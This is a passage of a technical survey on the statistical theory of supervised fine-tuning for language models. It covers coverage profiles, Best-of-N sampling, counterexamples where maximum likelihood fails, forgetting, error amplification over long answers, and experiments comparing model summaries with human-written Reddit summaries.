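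A real judge may be less harsh. If the demonstrator spreads its answers evenly over 1,000 correct wordings and the model always produces the same one, the model is never wrong, yet $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is 0.999 for every $N$. Coverage is a weaker requirement than matching the demonstrator's distribution, but it still penalizes a model for omitting correct wordings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a version that ignores the reasoning and looks only at the final answer. Its value is never larger than the original's, and it suffices for tasks graded only on the final answer.

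### What a low loss says about coverage

Few quantities can greatly exceed their own average, so a small KL divergence limits how often the ratio is large:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(q \,\|\, \pi) \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)}{\log(N/e)}, \qquad N > e.$$

If the KL divergence is 2, the bound is 0.55 at $N = 100$ and 0.24 at $N = 10{,}000$. It falls to 0.05 only when $N$ reaches about $6 \times 10^{17}$. The inequality can't be tightened much in general, because some pairs of distributions nearly attain it.

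The bound is weaker for long answers, because the KL divergence of a whole answer adds up over its tokens. A model with a KL divergence of 0.01 per token has a total of 2 on answers of 200 tokens and 20 on answers of 2,000. In the second case the bound at $N = 10{,}000$ is 2.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. By this bound alone, the number of draws that Best-of-N needs would grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

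A small example shows that even an infinite KL divergence can be harmless. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible answers, and the demonstrator gives one of them with probability 0.001. The maximum-likelihood model copies the frequencies in its data. With 1,000 demonstrations, there is a 37 per cent chance that the rare answer never appears, in which case the model gives it probability zero and the KL divergence is infinite. The expected KL divergence is therefore infinite too. When the rare answer is missing, the coverage profile is still only 0.001 at every $N$, because the demonstrator gives that answer one time in a thousand.

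More generally, let $p$ be the rare answer's probability and $n$ the number of demonstrations. If $n$ is well above $1/p$, the answer almost certainly appears often enough for the model to give it at least half its true probability, so coverage is perfect at ratios above 2. If $n$ is smaller, the model may give the answer too little probability, but then $p$ is at most of order $1/n$. In both cases the coverage profile is at most of order $1/n$, or $\log(1/\delta)/n$ for a bound that holds with probability $1 - \delta$.

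"Harmless" here means harmless relative to the demonstrator. If the only correct answer is one the demonstrator gives once in a thousand tries, sampling from a model that assigns it zero probability will never produce it, however many samples are drawn.

### Coverage improves faster than the loss

The main theorem extends this example to general classes of models. For a class $\Pi$ of candidates, let $\mathcal N(\alpha)$ be the smallest number of distributions that approximates every candidate to within $\alpha$ in the log-probability of every answer. With $\hat\pi$ for the maximum-likelihood candidate, as before, Theorem 4.1 of Chen and colleagues holds for $N \ge 8$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

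$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(q \,\|\, \hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon > 0}\left\{\frac{\log \mathcal N(\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\right\} + \frac{\log \mathcal N(c \log N) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The sign $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor, and $c$ is a small constant. The first term counts candidate models at fine resolution, as ordinary statistical bounds do, and then divides by $\log N$. The second term accounts for answers missing from the data by chance, as in the example with two answers. It counts models very coarsely: two models count as one if their probabilities never differ by more than a factor of $N^c$.

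The proof relies on the logarithm's heavy penalty for giving very low probability to the demonstrator's answers. Suppose a candidate leaves 1 per cent of those answers uncovered at $N = 10{,}000$. About 100 of 10,000 demonstrations will be uncovered, and on each the candidate's log-probability is at least 9.2 below the demonstrator's, for a total gap of at least about 920. The candidate can regain only a limited amount on the rest, because no model predicts the demonstrator's answers better on average than the demonstrator's own distribution does. Since that distribution is also a candidate, the one with poor coverage cannot have the highest likelihood. The proof needs no upper limit on the loss, so the length of the answer does not enter directly.

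How much of this is new? The squared Hellinger distance of the previous section already gives a bound without the length in it, since

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(q \,\|\, \pi) \le \frac{D_H^2(q, \pi)}{(1 - 1/\sqrt N)^2}.$$

For a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, this gives $\mathrm{Cov}_{100} \le 0.013$, whether or not the demonstrator is consistent. If a judge picks among 922 draws, the guarantee for a demonstrator who is right 80 per cent of the time rises from about 70 per cent to 77.

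However, the older bound barely improves as $N$ grows, while the bound in Theorem 4.1 improves modestly. Increasing $N$ from $100$ to $10{,}000$ halves the first term in Theorem 4.1 and has less effect on the second. Chen and colleagues prove that neither term can be removed in general.

The theorem assumes that training is realizable and that users' prompts are of the same kinds as those in the training data. It also describes the exact maximum-likelihood model, which training may not reach. The count of candidates is again unhelpful for a network with a billion parameters. In a simplified family of language models, Chen and colleagues show that plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each example, can leave a coverage profile that grows in proportion to answer length. Averaging each update over a small batch and rescaling the update by its own size removes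 this dependence on length.

### From the demonstrator's answers to the correct ones

Good coverage of a demonstrator who is always wrong is worthless, so the argument also needs data that already contain good answers. Suppose the demonstrator is right 10 per cent of the time on every prompt. Write $q^+$ for the distribution of its correct answers alone, which gives each of them ten times the probability that $q$ does. An answer can then be $N$ times rarer under the model than under $q^+$ only if it is at least $N/10$ times rarer than under $q$. In the worst case all the answers that the model neglects are correct ones, so their share also rises tenfold:

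$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(q^+ \,\|\, \pi) \le 10\,\mathrm{Cov}_{N/10}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

If the model leaves 1 per cent of the demonstrator's answers uncovered at a ratio of 100, it leaves at most 10 per cent of the correct answers uncovered at a ratio of 1,000. By the earlier formula, 9,211 draws then contain a correct answer on at least 89 per cent of prompts. This guarantee is very pessimistic, since a model that copied the demonstrator exactly would reach 99 per cent with 44 draws.

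The 10 per cent must hold on every prompt, not just on average. If a demonstrator is always right on a tenth of the prompts and always wrong on the others, the theorem guarantees nothing for the prompts the demonstrator gets wrong.

The same reasoning applies to the best demonstrator. In an even mixture of $k$ demonstrators, each answer has at least $1/k$ of the probability that the best demonstrator gives it, so a model that fits the mixture needs on the order of $k$ draws to match that demonstrator's chance of producing a good answer. In the worked example with two writers, two draws are enough, because they include a good answer with probability 0.84, compared with 0.8 for a single answer from the better writer.

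So repeated sampling can beat both the demonstrations and the best demonstrator. A single draw from a perfect fit can't beat either when prompts are randomly assigned. The improvement comes from whoever recognises the good answer among the samples. In this setting, maximum likelihood leaves good answers enough probability to be found by repeated sampling, but it does not make them typical. Even a model that copies its data exactly, and so has a coverage profile of zero at every ratio above 1, is wrong nine times in ten with this data.

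### The graph experiments

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on small transformers that find paths through graphs. Each graph has eight layers of four nodes between a start and a finish. Most nodes are dead ends, and exactly four paths reach the finish. The demonstrator picks one of the four by a rule, and the model succeeds if it produces that path.

They first pretrained the model on graphs from three classes in equal numbers. In the first class the demonstrator followed a rule about odd and even nodes, in the second it followed the opposite rule, and in the third it chose among the four paths at random. They then fine-tuned the model for 50,000 steps on a mixture that was 90 per cent the first class and 10 per cent the second. A graph's class can be calculated from the prompt, but the calculation involves half the nodes and proved too hard for the model to learn.

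The KL divergence fell steadily throughout fine-tuning. Coverage was best partway through and then got worse. At small $N$ the two measures predicted pass@N about equally well, but at larger $N$ (up to 12) coverage predicted it better.

Some arithmetic shows how a falling loss can do this. Suppose a model has learned both rules but not which one applies, so it can only divide its probability between them.

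| Probability on common / rare rule | KL divergence | $\mathrm{Cov}_4$ | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Training pushes the model towards the second row, which has the lower loss and is much better on a single draw. But it also makes the right path ten times less likely than it should be on the rare tenth of graphs. This does not contradict Theorem 4.1, because a model that cannot distinguish the classes cannot match the demonstrator. When the fit is imperfect, as it usually is, training can lower the loss while worsening coverage, and the same change that improves the first draw may be what worsens coverage.

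A second experiment varied the length of the paths, with 8, 16 or 24 layers. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to length, while $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ ended at the same level for all three. The design largely explains this result. In 94 per cent of the graphs only one path gets through, and the model learned these quickly. In another 5 per cent, half the layers have a fork, and the demonstrator follows a rule that the model could not learn. If the model guesses at every fork, each one adds to the KL divergence, but the graph counts only once towards coverage.

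Even then, the choice of $N$ matters. Guessing makes the demonstrator's path 16 times less likely than it should be with 8 layers, 256 times with 16 layers and 4,096 times with 24 layers, so all three count as uncovered at $N = 16$. At $N = 1{,}000$, only the 24-layer graphs would count as uncovered, and coverage would depend on length after all.

### Choosing a checkpoint by coverage

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and commonly keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations. In the graph task, this rule leads them to keep a late checkpoint with poor coverage. Computing the coverage profile directly requires the demonstrator's probabilities, which are unknown, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that uses the checkpoints in place of the demonstrator.

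For each pair of checkpoints, the rule counts the share of held-out demonstrations to which the rival gives at least $N$ times the candidate's probability. A candidate's mark is its highest share against any rival, and the candidate with the lowest mark wins. Suppose the candidates are the two rows of the table and $N = 4$. The even split gives the rare demonstrations five times the probability that the other row does, so the other row's mark is 0.10. The other row never gives a demonstration more than 1.8 times the even split's probability, so the even split wins with a mark of 0, although its loss is higher. In the graph experiment, the tournament also chose checkpoints with better pass@N than the rule based on KL divergence did.

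The tournament's guarantee holds even if no candidate matches the demonstrator, but it loses some precision. With the rule set at $N = 100$, the winner's coverage at a ratio of 1,000 is about as good as the best candidate's at a ratio of 10, plus 0.1 and a sampling error, all up to a constant factor. The result is the wrong guide for someone who will draw only one answer, because the table's winner is right half the time and its loser 82 per cent of the time.

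### Tests on later training

Coverage also matters to reinforcement learning, because if every answer sampled for a prompt scores zero, there is nothing to reinforce. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, produced it 0.5 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning and 10 per cent after. When they first used SFT to raise the starting rate to 14 per cent, the final rate was 98.7 per cent. A larger model that never produced the quotation before reinforcement learning did not learn to produce it.

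Clay and colleagues also found that partial credit for intermediate steps can get round the limit. On a competition mathematics problem, rewarding only the final answer raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 3.9 per cent to 10.2 per cent, while giving partial credit raised it to 92.2 per cent. They conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour with almost no initial probability. Their results support this better for low probabilities than for extremely small ones, because a version of the model they had trained down to zero stayed at zero even with partial credit.

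*TailSFT* shares four of its five authors with the original theory. In it, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) change SFT so that each step skips the demonstrations whose loss has fallen furthest since training began. They fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B, an open model, on mathematics and code, and compared the result with ordinary SFT in 18 pairings of training set and test. Pass@16 was higher in 15 of them, once by 17 percentage points, while pass@1 rose in nine and fell in nine. After identical reinforcement learning, the models trained with the modified SFT had higher pass@1 in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In three of those five they had started with lower pass@1, so choosing a model by its pass@1 after SFT would have meant picking the one that did worse after reinforcement learning.

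Studies of checkpoints report similar results. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that longer SFT of a 3-billion-parameter coding model raised its pass@1 before reinforcement learning but lowered the best pass@10 it reached during reinforcement learning, from 0.806 to 0.481. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that among robot-controller checkpoints with similar pass@1, those with higher pass@k at large $k$ did better after further training. This pattern did not hold for much earlier checkpoints, which had lower pass@1.

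Loss and coverage do not always conflict, however. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning code models for varied solutions, the epoch (one pass through the data) with the lowest held-out loss was also among the best for pass@100. On one programming benchmark, pass@100 was 0.884 after the first and second epochs and 0.872 after the third, by which time the held-out loss was also rising. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss was good enough there, but it fails in the graph task because the loss keeps falling while coverage gets worse.

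## Theorems and counterexamples where the assumptions fail

The guarantees so far require a set of candidate models that contains the demonstrator and is small enough for the available data. Nobody knows how to write down such a set for human demonstrators, because it would have to describe how particular people choose among the answers they could give. Describing what makes an answer correct may be easier, so Joshi and colleagues drop the assumption about the demonstrator and assume only that the true scoring rule belongs to a known finite set $\mathcal R$. Under this assumption, maximum likelihood can fail even when every demonstration is correct.

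### Correct demonstrations, wrong answers

Maximum likelihood is a way to select a model, so to apply it we must first turn the set of rules $\mathcal R$ into a set of models. The largest such set contains every model whose answers are all correct under a single rule in $\mathcal R$. It includes any demonstrator who is always right, but it is usually infinite, which makes the earlier bounds vacuous.

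Theorem 1 of Joshi and colleagues needs only two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under a strict rule only 0 is correct, and under a lenient rule both are. The strict rule is the true one, so every demonstration answers 0. A model that answers 0 on every training prompt and 1 on every other prompt belongs to the set, because all its answers are correct under the lenient rule, and no model has a higher likelihood. With 1,000 demonstrations and 10,000 equally common prompts, it is right at most 10 per cent of the time.

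A model that answers 0 everywhere has the same likelihood, so the theorem shows that likelihood alone gives no reason to pick the good model over the bad one. It does not predict that training will end badly.

Theorem 2 removes the tie. Each rule now has one model, which spreads its probability evenly over the answers that are correct under that rule. The set of models is as small as the set of rules, but it may no longer contain the demonstrator, in which case training is misspecified.

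The construction uses one prompt and 20 possible answers to bring accuracy down to 0.1. The demonstrator always gives the same answer, $y_0$. The true rule makes $y_0$ and ten other answers correct. A rival rule makes $y_0$ and the remaining nine answers correct, although those nine are wrong under the true rule.

| | Model from the true rule | Model from the rival rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it gives | $y_0$ and 10 other correct ones | $y_0$ and 9 wrong ones |
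| Probability of $y_0$ | 1/11 | 1/10 |
| Loss per demonstration | 2.40 | 2.30 |
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The rival model makes each demonstration 1.1 times as probable as the other model does, because it divides its probability among fewer answers. After 100 demonstrations, its likelihood is about 14,000 times higher. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the rival model, which is right a tenth of the time, and more data of this kind widens the gap in likelihood.

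It therefore does far worse than its demonstrations and the only demonstrator, which are both perfect. It can also do worse than the model before fine-tuning. If training had started from the model that follows the true rule, minimising the loss would have reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to 10 per cent.

Lowering the temperature would not help, because the ten answers are equally probable. Drawing several answers would, if something could recognise the correct one: 44 draws include $y_0$ with probability 0.99. Joshi and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\kappa$ be the largest number of correct answers that any rule allows for a prompt. Given

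$$n \ge \frac{\log|\mathcal R| + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

demonstrations, all of them correct, the chosen model gives at least one correct answer a probability of $1/\kappa$ or more, on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. With a million rules, 168 demonstrations are enough to cover 90 per cent of prompts with 95 per cent confidence. The catch is $\kappa$. It counts every acceptable wording, so for an essay it grows exponentially with length, and $1/\kappa$ is too small to be of use.

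### Modelling correctness instead of the demonstrator

Joshi and colleagues also give a learner that succeeds where likelihood fails. It keeps a weight for every rule in $\mathcal R$, starting at 1. For each prompt it adds up, for every possible answer, the weights of the rules under which that answer is correct, and gives the answer with the highest total. It then sees the demonstration, though never whether its own answer was right, and updates the weights:

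- If the demonstration is wrong under a rule, that rule's weight becomes zero.
- If the demonstration is right under a rule but the learner's answer is wrong, the weight doubles.
- If both are right under a rule, the weight stays the same.

This learner is correct from the start on the two counterexamples. The answer $y_0$ is correct under both rules, so it has the highest total. The answer 0 in Theorem 1 has the highest total for the same reason.

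The doubling is what makes the learner fast. If a rule under which the learner has just erred turns out to be the true one, that rule should have counted for more. The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had the highest total, so the weight that doubling adds is never more than the weight that elimination removes. The true rule always survives, and its weight doubles at every mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the starting total, $|\mathcal R|$. So

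$$M \le \log_2 |\mathcal R|.$$

With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes on a sequence of any length, while a plain majority vote among the surviving rules can make nearly half a million.

They turn the learner into a fixed model by stopping it at a random point in the training data for each new prompt. With a million rules and 10,000 correct demonstrations, this model answers correctly at least 96 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. A softer update handles imperfect demonstrators but learns at the slower $1/\sqrt n$ rate. Another version gives $k$ answers per prompt, chosen to satisfy different rules. If one correct answer is enough, it makes at most $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal R|$ mistakes, which is six for nine answers and a million rules.

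When demonstrations are flawless, switching to rules loses nothing in principle. Any small set of models that contains the demonstrator yields an equally small set of rules, each of which counts an answer as correct if the corresponding model could give it. The obstacle in practice is computation, because the learner stores and updates a weight for every rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the size of the scoring network. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to approximate the method for language models. They also leave open which set of rules to use, since pretraining produces a model that writes answers, not one that scores them. The method guarantees only that the learner will come close to the demonstrator, which gives no reason to expect better answers than the demonstrations contain.

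### Some failures belong to the data

Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, prove that even a cleverer learner does not always succeed with correct demonstrations. Their example has three possible answers. Under one rule, 2 and 3 are correct on every prompt. Under every other rule, 1 is correct on every prompt, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the prompt. If the demonstrator never gives the answer 1, the demonstrations look the same in both cases.

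Suppose a learner answers 1 on a fraction $p$ of new prompts. Under the exceptional rule, it errs on that fraction. Under any other rule, if the choice between 2 and 3 follows no pattern, it errs on half of the remaining prompts, or $(1-p)/2$. The larger of these two error rates is smallest at $p = 1/3$, where both equal $1/3$, however many demonstrations there are. A single test of whether 1 is correct would be enough to avoid these errors. If 1 is correct, the learner can always answer 1, and otherwise it can always answer 2.

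Even when demonstrations are sufficient, a learner may need far more of them than of complete sets of correct answers. If prompts have up to $\ell$ correct answers, Hanneke and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed for an error rate of $\varepsilon$ can grow as $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$, while the number of complete sets grows as $1/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms. For $\ell = 3$, halving the error rate can take eight times as many demonstrations but only about twice as many complete sets. The faster rate of Joshi and colleagues is consistent with this result because it requires a finite set of rules. The bound is useless for prose because $\ell$ is extremely large.

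The three-answer example matters more for fine-tuning, because it shows a limit on every method that learns from demonstrations alone. Labeling one of the model's own answers as right or wrong would supply the missing information, but changing the loss would not.

### How much of this carries over to a language model?

Neither model in Theorem 2 can make $y_0$ more probable without making the rest of its list equally probable. A large language model doesn't have this restriction. Training it to answer a prompt with $y_0$ raises the probability of $y_0$ on that prompt and lowers the total probability of all other outputs. Enough training would produce a model that always answers that prompt with $y_0$ and is always right. The counterexample therefore doesn't describe how a large network behaves on the prompts in its training data.

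New prompts are a closer match, because the model has to apply a general way of answering to them. If the demonstrations are consistent with two habits, one that produces a narrow range of answers and one that produces a wide range, the narrow habit tends to give each demonstration a higher probability, whether or not its other answers are correct. The graph task in the previous section, where the loss favoured the more common rule, is a milder case. Whether anything as severe as Theorem 2 happens in ordinary SFT is an open question, and Joshi and colleagues suggest only that matching the demonstrator's distribution may not be achievable in that setting.

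Theorem 1 depends on a model that behaves one way on every training prompt and the opposite way on all others. Such a split is unlikely in practice because a network uses the same parameters for all prompts and starts from pretrained values. But this makes the split unlikely because of the architecture, the optimiser and pretraining, so if SFT generalises well to new prompts, the likelihood objective is only partly responsible.

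### One bell curve and two peaks

A different worry about misspecification concerns the direction of the KL divergence. The forward divergence, which SFT minimises, averages over the demonstrator's answers. The reverse divergence averages over the model's own:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big].$$

Minimising the forward divergence is usually described as mass-covering, and minimising the reverse divergence as mode-seeking, where a "mode" is a separate peak of probability. The forward divergence is high if the model gives little probability to something the demonstrator often does, and the reverse divergence is high if the model often does something the demonstrator hardly ever does.

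The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a demonstrator with two peaks. Suppose answers are numbers and the demonstrator's peaks are equal bell curves centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The single curve with the lowest forward divergence matches the demonstrator's mean and variance, so its centre is 0 and its standard deviation is 3.16.

| Single curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
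|---|---|---|
| Wide, centred at 0 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow, on one peak | 8.31 | 0.69 |

The wide curve has a much lower forward divergence than the narrow one, but a higher reverse divergence. It puts 25 per cent of its probability within one unit of 0, where the demonstrator puts 2.3 per cent. Its most probable answer is 0, which is 28 times as probable under the wide curve as under the demonstrator. If the two peaks are two good ways of answering and a blend of them is bad, SFT gives worse answers than its demonstrations.

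The narrow curve avoids the blend, but the reverse divergence does not favor the better peak. If the answers near −3 are wrong and those near 3 are right, a curve on either peak has the same divergence of 0.69. Mode-seeking therefore does not select for quality, and neither does mass-covering.

The illustration also depends on the model having only one peak. If the model can have two, both divergences are zero when the fit is perfect, and neither produces a blend. A language model can give each of two opening words a probability of 0.5 and continue each differently, without placing probability in between. The problem can return when the model is too small, or the prompt contains too little information, for the model to keep two kinds of answer apart.

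Some training methods minimise the reverse divergence. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives on-policy distillation as a prominent example. In this method, a student model generates answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to them. Human demonstrations do not come with these probabilities, so a developer who has only demonstrations cannot use on-policy distillation directly.

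### When the usual ordering reverses

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found, in simulations with bell curves, that whether SFT or reinforcement learning better preserves a model's earlier behaviour depends on how many peaks the model has. The mass-covering account seems to predict that SFT will preserve more, because it should spread probability and so keep the old behaviour, while reinforcement learning, which corresponds to the reverse divergence, should abandon it for the new.

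They placed an old peak, representing prior knowledge, beside a new one, representing the target task. They measured the model's overlap with each on a scale from 0 to 1 and trained until overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9. For a model with one bell curve, the usual account was only narrowly right, since overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL.

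They then gave the model two bell curves, one of them already roughly on the old peak. Forward KL now removed 0.12 of the old overlap, while reverse KL left the old peak largely intact. Under forward KL, the spare curve first stretched towards the new peak, and then probability moved from the old curve to help cover the target. Under reverse KL, the spare curve shifted to the new peak. Both methods did much better with two curves than with one, but their ranking reversed.

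Experiments on real language models matter more than a simulation with bell curves, which proves little about them. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks as well as on mathematics and safety. For SFT, they kept only correct answers, generated by either a 70-billion-parameter Llama model or the starting model itself. Across models and tasks, SFT lost more accuracy on the other tasks than reinforcement learning did. When the larger model supplied the answers, SFT gained more than reinforcement learning on instruction following, but its losses elsewhere were even bigger. Lowering the learning rate reduced the losses, but the models then did not reach the same accuracy on the target task, even with more training.

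The relevant baseline is the model before fine-tuning, evaluated on prompts without demonstrations. Poor demonstrations cannot explain the losses, because the filter had removed the incorrect ones.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's analysis, discussed earlier, attributed the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning at the optimum to whether the training target includes the old behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for departing from the starting model keeps that behaviour in the target. Yet when Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, the balance of gains and losses stayed similar, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. The contents of the target therefore cannot fully explain the difference in practice, where training stops well short of an optimum. The source of the training answers also matters. SFT on answers from the starting model still caused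 forgetting, but generating fresh answers from the current model at the start of each epoch reduced it substantially. The loss alone cannot easily explain this reduction, because training still used the SFT loss.

### Do small errors stay small?

The best-known argument against training on single tokens is that errors compound, as described earlier. If each token carries a 1 per cent risk of error, 37 per cent of 100-token answers are free of error, but only about 0.004 per cent of 1,000-token answers are.

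The arithmetic is right, but it depends on three assumptions that may not hold: the error rate stays the same as answers get longer, every departure from the demonstrator is a mistake, and the model never recovers from a mistake. A model can choose another good wording, or correct an earlier slip in a calculation. Foster and colleagues' result also removes the explicit dependence on length when the model class contains the demonstrator, so the case to examine is the one where it doesn't.

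Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that output length then matters again. One of their counterexamples has two candidate models and two tokens, a and b. The demonstrator answers 1 per cent of prompts, the rare ones, with a string of b's and the rest with a string of a's. An answer is correct if it matches the demonstrator's exactly.

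- **Model A** is perfect except on the rare prompts, where it picks every token by a coin flip.
- **Model B** is perfect on the rare prompts. On a certain group of the others, it gets the first token wrong a fifth of the time.

In this construction, the group that causes problems for Model B grows with answer length. The following numbers use the coin-flip version of Model A.

| Tokens per answer | Share of prompts that trouble B | Loss of A | Loss of B | Errors of A | Errors of B |
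|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 35% | 0.35 | 0.08 | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 69% | 0.69 | 0.15 | 1.0% | 13.9% |

Model B always has the lower loss, so maximum likelihood picks it given enough data, even though at 100 tokens it makes 14 times as many errors as Model A. This happens because the loss adds up over tokens, whereas a grader can mark an answer wrong only once. On a rare prompt, Model A's answer is almost certain to be wrong after a few tokens, but each further coin flip still adds 0.69 to the loss. Maximum likelihood therefore favors a model with a moderate error rate on many prompts over one with a huge loss on a few.

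The loss attached to the better model's failures grows with length. This mechanism differs from the drift in the usual compounding argument because Model B makes its only mistake on the first token and continues normally afterwards.

### How far the damage can go, and what would prevent it

Rohatgi and colleagues also bound the damage. Let $W$ be the largest factor by which the demonstrator's probability for a token exceeds any candidate's, and $m$ the number of tokens. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, and up to constant factors,

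$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, q) \lesssim \frac{m \log W}{\delta}\, \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_H^2(\pi, q) + \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta) + \log W \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Only the second term vanishes as data accumulate, so the chosen model's squared distance from the demonstrator can be about $m \log W$ times the best candidate's, and the counterexample shows that this happens. If some candidate gives a demonstrated token almost no probability, $W$ is very large and the chosen model can be arbitrarily bad. When the demonstrator is itself a model, mixing a little of its token probabilities into the loss replaces $\log W$ with a logarithm of the length and the number of demonstrations.

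The information needed to avoid the damage is present in the data. A method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, compares candidates in pairs on whole answers. Where one candidate gives a demonstration $t$ times the probability that its rival does, the comparison charges it

$$\tau(t) = \frac{1 - \sqrt t}{1 + \sqrt t},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. In the 100-token example, each rare prompt counts against Model A by almost exactly 1 instead of by 69. Each prompt that troubles Model B counts in A's favour by 0.056, and there are 69 times as many of those, for a total of 3.9. Model A wins. In general the chosen model's squared distance is then within a constant factor of the best candidate's, plus a term that shrinks with more data, whatever the length.

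For neural networks, however, comparing every candidate with every other is impractical. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that even for simple models that score each token by a weighted sum of fixed features, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, assuming that a standard cryptographic problem is hard. They also prove that, for a vocabulary of two tokens, learning blocks of $K$ tokens at a time reduces the factor from $m$ to $m/K$, but the computation required rises steeply with $K$.

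They also prove that any method built from separate token-by-token losses must, in the worst case, amplify error by a factor proportional to $m$, even with unlimited data. In their construction, however, the best model's squared distance from the demonstrator is $2^{-m}$, so for 100 tokens even the amplified error is far too small to notice. They acknowledge this weakness and leave a stronger construction as an open problem.

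A more serious doubt is whether distance from the demonstrator is the right measure for long text. Suppose the best candidate model's squared distance from the demonstrator is only 0.01 on each token, independently. Over 1,000 tokens the squared distance is 1.99, when the maximum is 2. A guarantee that the trained model's distance is at most some multiple of the best candidate's then gives almost no information, even if the multiple is 1. The model's answers may still be good, since two writers can word everything differently and both be right. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves question whether this notion of misspecification is meaningful for pretraining language models. They show that likelihood training can amplify errors more as text gets longer when the model class is too limited, but how much this happens in SFT has to be measured.

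### Asking the demonstrator about the model's own text

Demonstrations show how the demonstrator continues their own text, but not what they would do after a mistake by the model. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study a method that lets the learner act, queries the demonstrator in the situations the learner reaches, and trains the learner on the replies. The learner then has to represent only the demonstrator's value function, which is the expected score after each possible next step if the demonstrator takes over from there. It doesn't have to represent how the demonstrator chooses among equally good steps.

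Viano and colleagues extend the idea of modelling correctness to answers produced step by step. They point out that the learner of Joshi and colleagues treats a whole answer as a single choice, and that its updates are intractable for long answers. Their method replaces the search over complete answers with small updates to the next token. They also prove that interaction is necessary if the only assumption is that the learner can represent the value function. Without interaction, the number of fixed demonstrations that any method needs grows with the number of possible situations or with the complexity of the demonstrator's behaviour.

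In simulated control tasks with the learner's network shrunk relative to the demonstrator's, the method scored higher than plain imitation, interactive imitation without value functions, and a value-based method without interaction. Its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's. These tasks are very different from writing text, and the guarantee is as impractical as the others. The number of queries in the bound grows as $m^5/\varepsilon^4$, which for 100 steps and an error of 0.1 is $10^{14}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The method also needs a demonstrator that can respond to the learner's own text on request, so it could work with a teacher model but not with a fixed set of human answers.

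## Experiments comparing the quality of outputs with the quality of demonstrations

The theorems imply that judges comparing a demonstrator's answer with one sampled from a perfectly fitted model should prefer the model's answer half the time. A lower rate suggests a poor fit, while a higher rate means that the decoding method, or an error in the fit that happened to help, has improved on the demonstrations.

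### Reddit summaries by people and by models

The summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, the source of the 2020 complaint, compared the quality of outputs and demonstrations using Reddit posts. Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post under the heading "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), and these summaries served as the demonstrations. The team started with about 3 million posts and removed duplicates, posts on unsuitable topics, and posts with summaries shorter than 24 or longer than 48 tokens. That left 123,169 posts, of which they held out about 5 per cent.

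All the models used greedy decoding, which had worked better than higher temperatures in an earlier test. Paid labellers gave each summary an overall score from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Share with the top score |
|---|---|
| Reddit users | 23% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model after SFT | 20% |
| Model of the same size trained further on human feedback | 45% |

The right-hand column estimates $C_\tau$ with a threshold of 7. SFT produced slightly fewer top-scoring summaries than the demonstrators, while training on human feedback produced about twice as many. The averaging argument does not cover greedy decoding, so greedy decoding could have improved on the demonstrations here, but it did not.

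In head-to-head comparisons, labellers preferred a supervised model's summary to the Reddit user's 43 per cent of the time. They preferred summaries from a model a tenth of that size, trained with human feedback, to the Reddit user's 61 per cent of the time.

Some of that advantage came from length, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries and labellers tended to prefer those. To correct for this, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from the sources of the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gave the predicted preference at equal length. The correction lowered the feedback-trained models' win rates by about five percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65 per cent of the time. Length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback-trained and supervised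 models of that size.

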